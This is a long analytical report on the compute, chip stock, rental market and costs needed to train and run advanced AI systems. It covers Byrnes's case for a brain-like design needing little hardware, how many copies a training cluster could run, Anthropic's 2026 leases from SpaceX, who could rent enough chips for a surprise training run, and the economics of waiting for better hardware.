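The formula gives about 930 million chip-hours and $1.9 billion for 10²⁷ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Using 8-bit numbers could reduce the cost to about $1 billion. Poleg reports a lower figure in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That figure covers energy and part of the hardware's purchase price, whereas rent also includes the owner's profit. The database can also miss runs whose developers disclose little.

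The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, practice data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23 and 12 per cent of their research computing budgets on final runs. The first project to build a system may therefore have to pay for several times as much computing as the successful run uses. A rival that learns which ideas worked might skip much of the exploration, although three companies are too few to show how much this would save.

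Current models show how much compute their own level of ability takes, but not how much more the first human-level system would need. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Training runs of around 10²⁷ FLOP have therefore not yet produced a reliable substitute for a skilled researcher at that organisation, but the missing part may not be compute.

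A smaller training run can produce a better model. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of data. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute at its earlier rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Could a different design need far less?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that the right program would need very little hardware. His 2023 post lowers Carlsmith's count to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second, which he considers more realistic. He thinks one FLOP per signal is enough, so 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than sufficient. A program would only have to do the same useful work as neurons, not imitate them. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

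The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, peaks at about 8×10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a PC with one such card could run, at human speed, a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate was for a mature version of the system, about three years after the method behind it became widely known.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that one gaming card could also train the system, using a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at full speed would need about a year to do a thousandth of that. Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. The human genome is small, so the design of the brain must be simple enough to fit in it. Byrnes concludes that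 a compact and powerful way of learning exists and that language models do not use it.

If this is correct, tens of thousands of individuals and groups could train such a system as soon as they knew how. Only software would limit when it arrived, and the hardware overhang would already be enormous.

Memory is probably the weakest part of the case for a single card. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that 30 years of human learning takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and moves a similar number of bytes in and out of memory. An RTX 4090 can move about 10¹² bytes a second, so moving that much data in 30 years would take 100 to 10,000 cards. The AI writer Jacob Cannell reached a similar estimate, about 1,000 GPUs, also because of memory.

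Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, and that a person uses only a small part of that information at any moment. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised thousands of books. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold all the information in a brain near the new limit. Byrnes nevertheless kept his headline probabilities.

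Other forecasters expected a much higher requirement. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median of 108 predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus was that a human-level system would need 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considered this at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected the forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms, or had a less capable system in mind than he did.

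A more general objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable idea. Byrnes concedes that late breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He points out that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Byrnes doubts that language models will be more than a helpful tool in finding the new design.

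Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers might miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with far more hardware, as IBM did in chess. The first system could then need a large cluster even if a later version ran on a PC. Byrnes thinks the first system could just as well come from a university group or a start-up, since people do far more experiments on small machines than on giant ones. His argument suggests that a very low computing requirement is possible, but much of it depends on his own view of how the brain computes, and nobody has yet built a system of this kind that could test it.

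### From one training run to many copies

Brains and current AI models also differ in how much more computing they take to train than to run. Byrnes calculates that raising a child to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing that the engineer's brain then does in a year of work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who estimates that this ratio might be several hundred million. A project that finished training in one year could then use the same hardware to run about 20 copies at the brain's ratio, or hundreds of millions at Karnofsky's.

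One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman among others, is that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the difference.

The size of the model does not matter for a basic estimate of the number of copies. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in 100 days:

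1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster processes about 2.3 million tokens a second during training.
2. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, against 6 for training, so the same cluster could in principle produce about 7 million tokens a second.
3. If each copy writes 20 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 350,000 copies.

On Byrnes's measure, this training run costs about 100,000 times as much as one copy's work for a year.

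Real systems produce far fewer tokens than this, mostly because of how they use memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that inference has two stages. The model first reads the whole input at once, which keeps the processors busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored results from processing the earlier tokens, so the processors spend much of this stage waiting for data.

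Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. They can also use the idle processors to handle the next users' inputs. But the model keeps a separate cache of intermediate results for each user, which grows with the length of the text, so serving users together helps less on long tasks.

Epoch AI estimated how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At its peak of 7.2×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the rack would produce about 11 million tokens a second. After comparing its calculations with real tests, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Part of the difference is the computing needed to read the input. The chips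 also achieved only about 65 per cent of their peak computing speed and 30 per cent of peak memory speed.

The figure of 350,000 copies already allows for the fact that a training run does not use the full capacity of its chips. If the run used 30 per cent of that capacity, the Kimi estimate implies about eight times fewer copies, or around 40,000. Longer inputs reduce the number much more. Epoch AI found that the same chips would produce 40 times fewer output tokens if each request had 128,000 tokens of input, as a long programming session might.

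Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which further reduces the number of copies the hardware can run. If a copy writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, it must produce 220 tokens a second to deliver 20 tokens of answer, and the number of copies falls by a factor of 11.

| Conditions | Approximate number of copies |
|---|---|
| Ideal calculation | 350,000 |
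| Realistic serving, 8,000-token inputs | 40,000 |
| The same, with ten reasoning tokens per answer token | 4,000 |
| Realistic serving, 128,000-token inputs, no extra reasoning | 1,000 |

The lower figures are only a rough guide, since a different model or chip would change them. Epoch AI also assumed that every request starts from scratch. An AI agent that keeps its notes between steps does not have to reread everything, so the last row is probably too pessimistic for long-running work. Newer hardware is also helping. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone had grown 2.6-fold.

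A large developer could also run copies of the system on hardware outside its training cluster. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a tenth of the year's research computing had gone to a single 100-day run, that run would have occupied a little under a fifth of the company's hardware. Using all of its hardware, the company could run about five times as many copies as on the training cluster alone, but it would have to shut down its products and its other research.

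### When running costs limit a release

Developers have already trained models that they could not easily serve. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model was giant and expensive and that the company had run out of GPUs. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got it first, and those on the $20 plan had to wait for more chips. That August, Altman told journalists that OpenAI had better models that it lacked the capacity to offer.

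Hardware was probably not the only reason OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 so soon. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought the model was worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic. A company can easily drop an expensive and disappointing model, but it would have taken chips from other uses to run a much better one. Altman's statement in August is stronger evidence of a hardware limit, but he gave outsiders no way to check how good the unreleased models were.

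In 2026 the shortages limited how much customers could use existing models, and Anthropic cut its quotas at busy hours. That April Anthropic also limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and charged them five times as much per token as for its earlier model Opus 4.6. But it said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and a high price does not prove a high running cost. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates from chip specifications that, after paying for computing, Anthropic keeps 83 to 89 per cent of what it charges for its later models Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The estimate depends on guesses about the size of both models.

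Such limits may not last long, because the price of a given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites typical falls of 10- to 13-fold a year, and a drop from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens for the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020. In September 2026, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reported that mid-range models offered 90 per cent of the ability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) described a price war that month that could hurt developers' profit margins.

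Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices for a given AI ability. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If prices for a given ability fall tenfold in a year, the remaining factor of almost seven must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. Smaller models and better software need no new hardware, so a developer that could run only 1,000 copies of a new system on its cluster might run several thousand equally capable ones on the same machines a year later. However, a smaller model that matches the original on a test may still be worse at other work.

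## How much hardware exists, and what renting it involves

A training run of around 10²⁷ FLOP, similar to the largest runs of 2026, would occupy about 200,000 H100s for three months. The world has far more chips than that, but a project without its own machines depends on how much hardware suppliers will lease, for how long, and in what block sizes.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. The measure is only a rough guide to useful capacity, because real performance can differ from the specification.

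Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its 90 per cent range for a given chip typically spans a factor of two.

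Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Growth slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured. Applying these two rates to the figure for the end of 2025 gives roughly 50 to 65 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026. About 72 per cent of the capacity delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

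Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. These companies rent chips to customers, supply their own AI laboratories, and run products such as the systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI describes these three uses in *AI Chip Owners* but could not rank them by size.

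The leading AI developers are not necessarily large owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Epoch AI has estimated how much capacity the five largest developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
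| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million, probably less than half of the capacity then in operation. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific software and much else. Most of these chips were already earning money for someone, so a newcomer could not simply draw on them as a reserve.

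The reserve may also shrink. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the two biggest independent developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

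Single sites are small compared with the world total. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The two Colossus data centres in Memphis, which xAI built before SpaceX absorbed the company in February 2026, together held about 550,000. Colossus 2 alone now holds 1.5 million, which is 2 or 3 per cent of the likely world stock at the end of 2026.

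### From an hourly hire to a long lease

The simplest way to rent is on demand. A customer opens an account with a cloud company, hires some chips by the hour and stops paying when the work is done. Many providers also sell "spot" capacity at a discount, but can take the machines back at short notice. Spot machines suit work that can stop and restart, such as generating practice data. They are a poor choice for a large training run, where losing some of the chips can halt all the others.

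A customer that wants thousands of chips for several months normally has to sign a contract reserving particular hardware for a fixed term, and it pays whether or not it uses the machines. Some recent leases run for three to five years. According to company filings quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's leases are typically for three years, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice after an initial period of some months. Someone who needs a cluster for 100 days may therefore have to pay for six months or more.

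The supplier also has to trust the customer. If it sets aside thousands of chips for a start-up that then runs out of money, it loses rent until it finds another customer. It therefore has good reason to ask for a deposit, payment in advance or a guarantee from a richer company. Lenders also care who the customer is. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that some of Anthropic's future capacity depends on suppliers raising money against their contracts with it. A contract with an unknown company would be much harder to borrow against.

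The supplier then has to install the hardware. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to turn delivered hardware into a service customers were paying for. By the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. The wait is far longer if the supplier lacks suitable chips or a building to put them in.

### Why connected chips are harder to rent

Ten thousand chips in one cluster are harder to find than ten thousand separate chips, because the supplier must have them in one place, on a fast network, and free at the same time. If a supplier owns 100,000 chips and a tenth are idle on an average day, those 10,000 may be spread across several buildings, and customers may want many of them back the next morning.

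To offer a single block, the supplier has to leave chips idle as leases expire until enough neighbouring machines are free. If 10,000 chips stood idle for an average of two months at a market rent of $5 an hour per chip, the supplier would lose about $73 million in rent, so it will do this only for a customer whose contract is worth considerably more.

The chips should also be alike, because a slow group delays all the others at every step. A developer can give weaker chips less work, but then it has to redesign the run around that mixture of hardware. Old network equipment causes similar delays.

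Large customers still tend to pay less per chip, because they commit to renting far more chips for longer. In late 2026 SpaceX was charging small renters about $15 an hour for each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, while big customers such as Anthropic and Google paid $10 to $12. The size and length of the commitment are a bigger obstacle for a newcomer than the hourly price.

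### The price of a training run

Consider a project that rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. In the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have traditionally used for training, an H100 peaks at about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half the 8-bit speed listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A hundred days is 8.64×10⁶ seconds, so the run does:

**10,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP**

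The run takes 24 million chip-hours. The rent for the H200 is a close guide to the current price, since the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) reports a market rate of $6.53 an hour at the end of November and an offer from SpaceX of about $5 an hour for a large batch in early 2027. At those rates the run would cost between $120 million and $157 million, compared with $48 million at the $2 an hour used in the previous section's example.

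This is about 1.7 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and close to what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Training at this scale is no longer exceptional. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts more than 30 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Grok 4 took about 15 times as much compute as this run would.

However, the resulting model would probably be much better than GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2023, a run of this size using the best methods of 2026 would match a run with about 27 times as much compute using the methods of 2023. But the newcomer would have to know the newer methods, and the leading companies keep many of them secret.

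Experiments, failed attempts and a minimum rental term would also push the bill above the price of one successful run. If the supplier required a full year at $5 per chip per hour, the same 10,000 chips would cost $438 million.

### How Anthropic ran short of chips

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how a rich company gets hardware quickly. It began the year with less computing capacity than OpenAI. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for its programming tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork surprised the company.

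Customers noticed the shortage most when Europe and the Americas were both at work. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic began to count use between 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. London time more heavily against subscribers' limits. This moved some demand to quieter hours, but not enough to offset the growth in demand.

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. The owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models and competes directly with Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". Alderson writes that the new capacity allowed Anthropic to lift the peak-hour restrictions.

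SpaceX had such a large site to spare partly because of technical problems. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled to link Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than ten miles away. Signals took too long to travel between the campuses, the network equipment was ageing, and the site contained several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas SpaceX's newer buildings use only Blackwell chips.

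These problems matter much less for inference, which was what Anthropic urgently needed. They also mainly concerned joining Colossus 1 to other sites, so it may still have been useful for training by itself. Alderson suggests that SpaceX also leased it out because demand for Grok had probably fallen short of the company's plans, and because the rent improved its accounts just before it sold shares to the public.

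The first terms appeared in SpaceX's share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. The final version of the prospectus, in June, gave the total as about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, or a little over $5 per chip-hour. Google agreed soon afterwards to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. Alderson guesses that these were newer chips.

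Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Anthropic could have left after about six months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for this short commitment. Even so, it could have cost Anthropic up to $7.5 billion, which few other companies could have afforded.

Anthropic then rented much more. Its registration statement of October 26, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, puts the total at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports the same total from the filings. Anthropic expected to receive all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on.

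The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because the agreements can end early. Either company can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement starting in January 2027 and on the second starting in March, so Anthropic could lose the first block by early April and the second by the end of May.

A notice period of this length could interrupt a long training run. If SpaceX gave notice in the first ten days of a 100-day run, the lease would end before the run finished. The tenant could save its progress and continue elsewhere, but only if it found another suitable cluster within three months.

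Anthropic has been paying extra to get computing power quickly. Its amended filing reports $5.0 billion of short-term computing in one quarter, at a higher cost than its long-term contracts. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

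The long-term contracts are larger still. Anthropic's draft prospectus, seen by Reuters, described at least $518 billion of spending over a decade with six partners, most of which could not be cancelled, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the public version raised the figure to as much as $567 billion and included plans for Anthropic's own data centres. Much of this capacity will take years to arrive. Anthropic expected to spend only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable deals by the end of September 2027.

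Anthropic thus obtained more than 200,000 chips within months of running short, but the circumstances were unusual. Its revenue was growing fast, and a rival happened to own a finished data centre it did not fully need. A project with the same budget in another year might have found nothing of that size to rent.

### The market turns

Chip rents rose through most of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and attributed this mainly to buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. Prices rose again in the autumn, and even after a small fall in November, the rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was 48 per cent higher than in late August.

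Then the market weakened abruptly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Its figures, as relayed by the Chinese newswire report 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), show multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips falling by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Other prices fell less:

| Type of rental | Change by late November 2026 |
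|---|---|
| Small Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | From about $15 an hour to $10–12 |
| B300, market index | Down 24% since mid-October |
| H200, market index | Down 16% since early November |
| B200, market index | Down 9% since early November |
| Three- to five-year B200 and B300 leases signed by one start-up | 20% below October's average |

The reports give several causes. New US rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which freed some of that hardware for American customers. Borrowing had become more expensive, and delays in building data centres had reduced demand for chips. Suppliers also expected a large increase in new hardware. JPMorgan forecast in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

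In December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups seemed to have rented more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Subletting adds to the supply of small and medium-sized blocks, but a start-up's spare servers are unlikely to form a cluster big enough for a leading model.

It is less clear whether large clusters became easier to get. Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut for small clusters but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. His claim fits the difference between connected and loose chips, but he had an obvious interest in keeping his own company's prices up. No independent index in these reports tracks large clusters separately.

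Parekh reports that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027. Anthropic was about to receive much more capacity from SpaceX, so it was probably replacing old chips with new ones rather than cutting back. The offer is still evidence that a new customer could rent a large cluster.

The glut may not last. Epoch AI's earlier study of a possible compute crunch found that demand for the output of AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A few weeks of falling prices do not overturn that trend, and suppliers who lose money may order fewer chips.

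### Who could rent enough for a surprise attempt

A surprise attempt would be a run large enough to move well ahead of existing models, by a group that few people were watching. The table scales up the 10,000-chip example, with the same 100 days, 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, at $5 per chip-hour:

| Compute | H100s or H200s needed | Rent for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | $120 million |
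| 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP | 50,000 | $600 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | $3.5 billion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | $35 billion |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips and the rent, if the project managed to do it without damaging the model.

Many companies, most national governments and some very rich individuals could afford the hardware in the first row, but university laboratories normally could not. With current methods, it would produce a good model but not one that competed with the leaders. It would be enough for a breakthrough only if the new design needed much less compute than today's, as Byrnes expects.

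A well-funded start-up could afford the option in the second row, renting the H200s that Anthropic is giving up. With a six-month minimum, it would pay about $1.1 billion. In the first 100 days, the H200s would supply a third of the compute used for Grok 4, or two-thirds with 8-bit arithmetic. In the tight market of early 2026, the same start-up might not have found a cluster to rent, even with the money. By December, a newcomer could plausibly rent enough hardware for a training run within a factor of three of the largest in 2025.

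Matching the largest runs of 2026 is much harder. A project would need a site about as big as Colossus 1, and the owner would have to move out or evict other customers. Almost no start-up could afford even the rent. A large technology company or a rich government could pay it, but a deal that size involves suppliers, lenders and often public filings, so the attempt might not stay secret.

No one could rent enough hardware for a 10²⁸ FLOP run. It would need nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2, or almost all of Colossus 2 if it used 8-bit arithmetic. A project would have to link several giant sites, run for longer or use a more efficient design.

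Companies that control large fleets of chips can divert some from other work instead of looking for a supplier. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would take about 150,000 H100s for 100 days, less than a tenth of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A sudden large run is therefore much more likely to come from one of the few leading companies than from an unknown group with a rented cluster.

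## When waiting for better hardware pays

A project that can't get enough chips today can wait until its money buys more. It will then compute faster, so if the calculation is long enough, it will finish sooner than if it had started today.

### The waiting rule

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory worked out when waiting for a faster computer lets a calculation finish sooner. Their short and partly joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumes that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a calculation that would take 40 months on a computer bought today would finish at about the same time if its owner waited two years and bought one about 2.5 times as fast. If the owner waited only ten months, it would finish sooner, about 37 months from today.

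Suppose a job takes *N* months on today's hardware and the owner waits *s* months before buying a computer. The job finishes after:

***s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months**

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the run. For a job that would take *N* months on today's hardware, the first month of waiting shortens the run by about *N* × ln 2 ÷ 18 months. Waiting therefore saves time only if *N* is greater than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. For a longer job, setting the derivative of the total time to zero gives the best wait, 26 × ln(*N*/26) months. The run itself then takes about 26 months, however large the job is.

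| Length if started now | Best wait | Total time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | None | 20 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 5.5 years |
| 100 years | 100 months | 10.5 years |

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, describes the same calculation as a race between two research groups. One starts immediately on the best computer available and never upgrades it, while the other waits for a faster machine. The group that starts first wins if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years (again 26 months). Frenkel adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

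### The longest training run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied this reasoning to AI. Their developer has a fixed budget and wants as much computing as possible by a deadline, *T*. It buys its chips on the start date, *S*, and uses them until the deadline. If price-performance starts at *H*₀ and grows at a continuous rate *g*, each dollar buys this much computing:

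**(*T* − *S*) × *H*₀ × *e*^(*gS*)**

Differentiating with respect to *S* and setting the result to zero gives *g*(*T* − *S*) = 1, so the best run length is:

***T* − *S* = 1/*g***

During a short delay, the chips improve by a fraction *g* per year, while the remaining time, *T* − *S*, shrinks by a fraction 1/(*T* − *S*) per year. If the run would last longer than 1/*g*, the better chips are worth more than the lost time, and the developer should wait. The best run length does not depend on the date of the deadline. With an 18-month doubling time, 1/*g* is 26 months, the same threshold as in 1999.

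Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which made *g* about 0.281 a year and the best length for a training run 3.55 years. Better algorithms and bigger budgets give a developer more reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to *g*. An older study of image recognition had found that algorithmic efficiency rose 44-fold over seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. Budgets had grown faster, at 1.03 a year.

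| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, covers developers that can add new chips to a training run in progress. They have no reason to wait for a bigger budget, because they can spend new money as it arrives. They still have a reason to wait for better algorithms, since the training method is mostly fixed once the run begins.

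In a 2025 update, Epoch AI replaced the old rates with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 35 per cent yearly gain in price-performance. The best length for a training run is then 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left budget growth out of this estimate because it thought developers could add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

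Epoch AI also found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 across 38 language models, each among the five largest when published. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

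The largest runs with known lengths have not followed this trend recently. Epoch AI's list of training times gives:

| Model | Published | Training time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1×10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
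| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP |

Training compute grew about 17-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 3, but training runs did not get longer. If GPT-4's training time had grown 1.4-fold a year, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. The list ends in July 2025, so runs may have lengthened since, but on this evidence May 2027 looks too early. Some smaller models took longer to train. Falcon-180B took 180 days in 2023, and OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, took 296 days.

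At the 2025 rates, a 100-day training run provides 71 per cent as much effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) as an 8.6-month run with the same deadline, despite being less than half as long. The shorter run makes up some of the difference by starting later, on newer chips and with newer methods. A developer might well accept the remaining loss in exchange for a simpler run or more time for experiments beforehand.

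### How fast chips and algorithms are improving

Newer data show faster hardware progress. Epoch AI calculated the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, covering 24 types of chip. This average grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, compared with 2.46 years in the 2022 estimate.

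A separate history of Nvidia's chips since the mid-2000s gives a similar result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that their speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and their launch prices every 5.03 years. Dividing one trend by the other implies that speed per dollar rose by roughly 41 per cent a year.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data in and out of memory, improved much more slowly. It doubled about every 3.3 years, and because prices rose, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 7 per cent a year. Waiting for better chips therefore helps a project much less if memory bandwidth limits its work, as it often does when a trained model is generating long answers.

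Hardware also improves unevenly. According to Epoch AI, price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A project that waited through the first period would have gained almost nothing. Some companies can get cheaper computing without waiting. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the average performance per dollar, equal to more than two years of average progress. This comparison favours Google, though, because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while most other buyers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

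Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold gain each year, and Gundlach and colleagues used falling prices to estimate a threefold annual gain.

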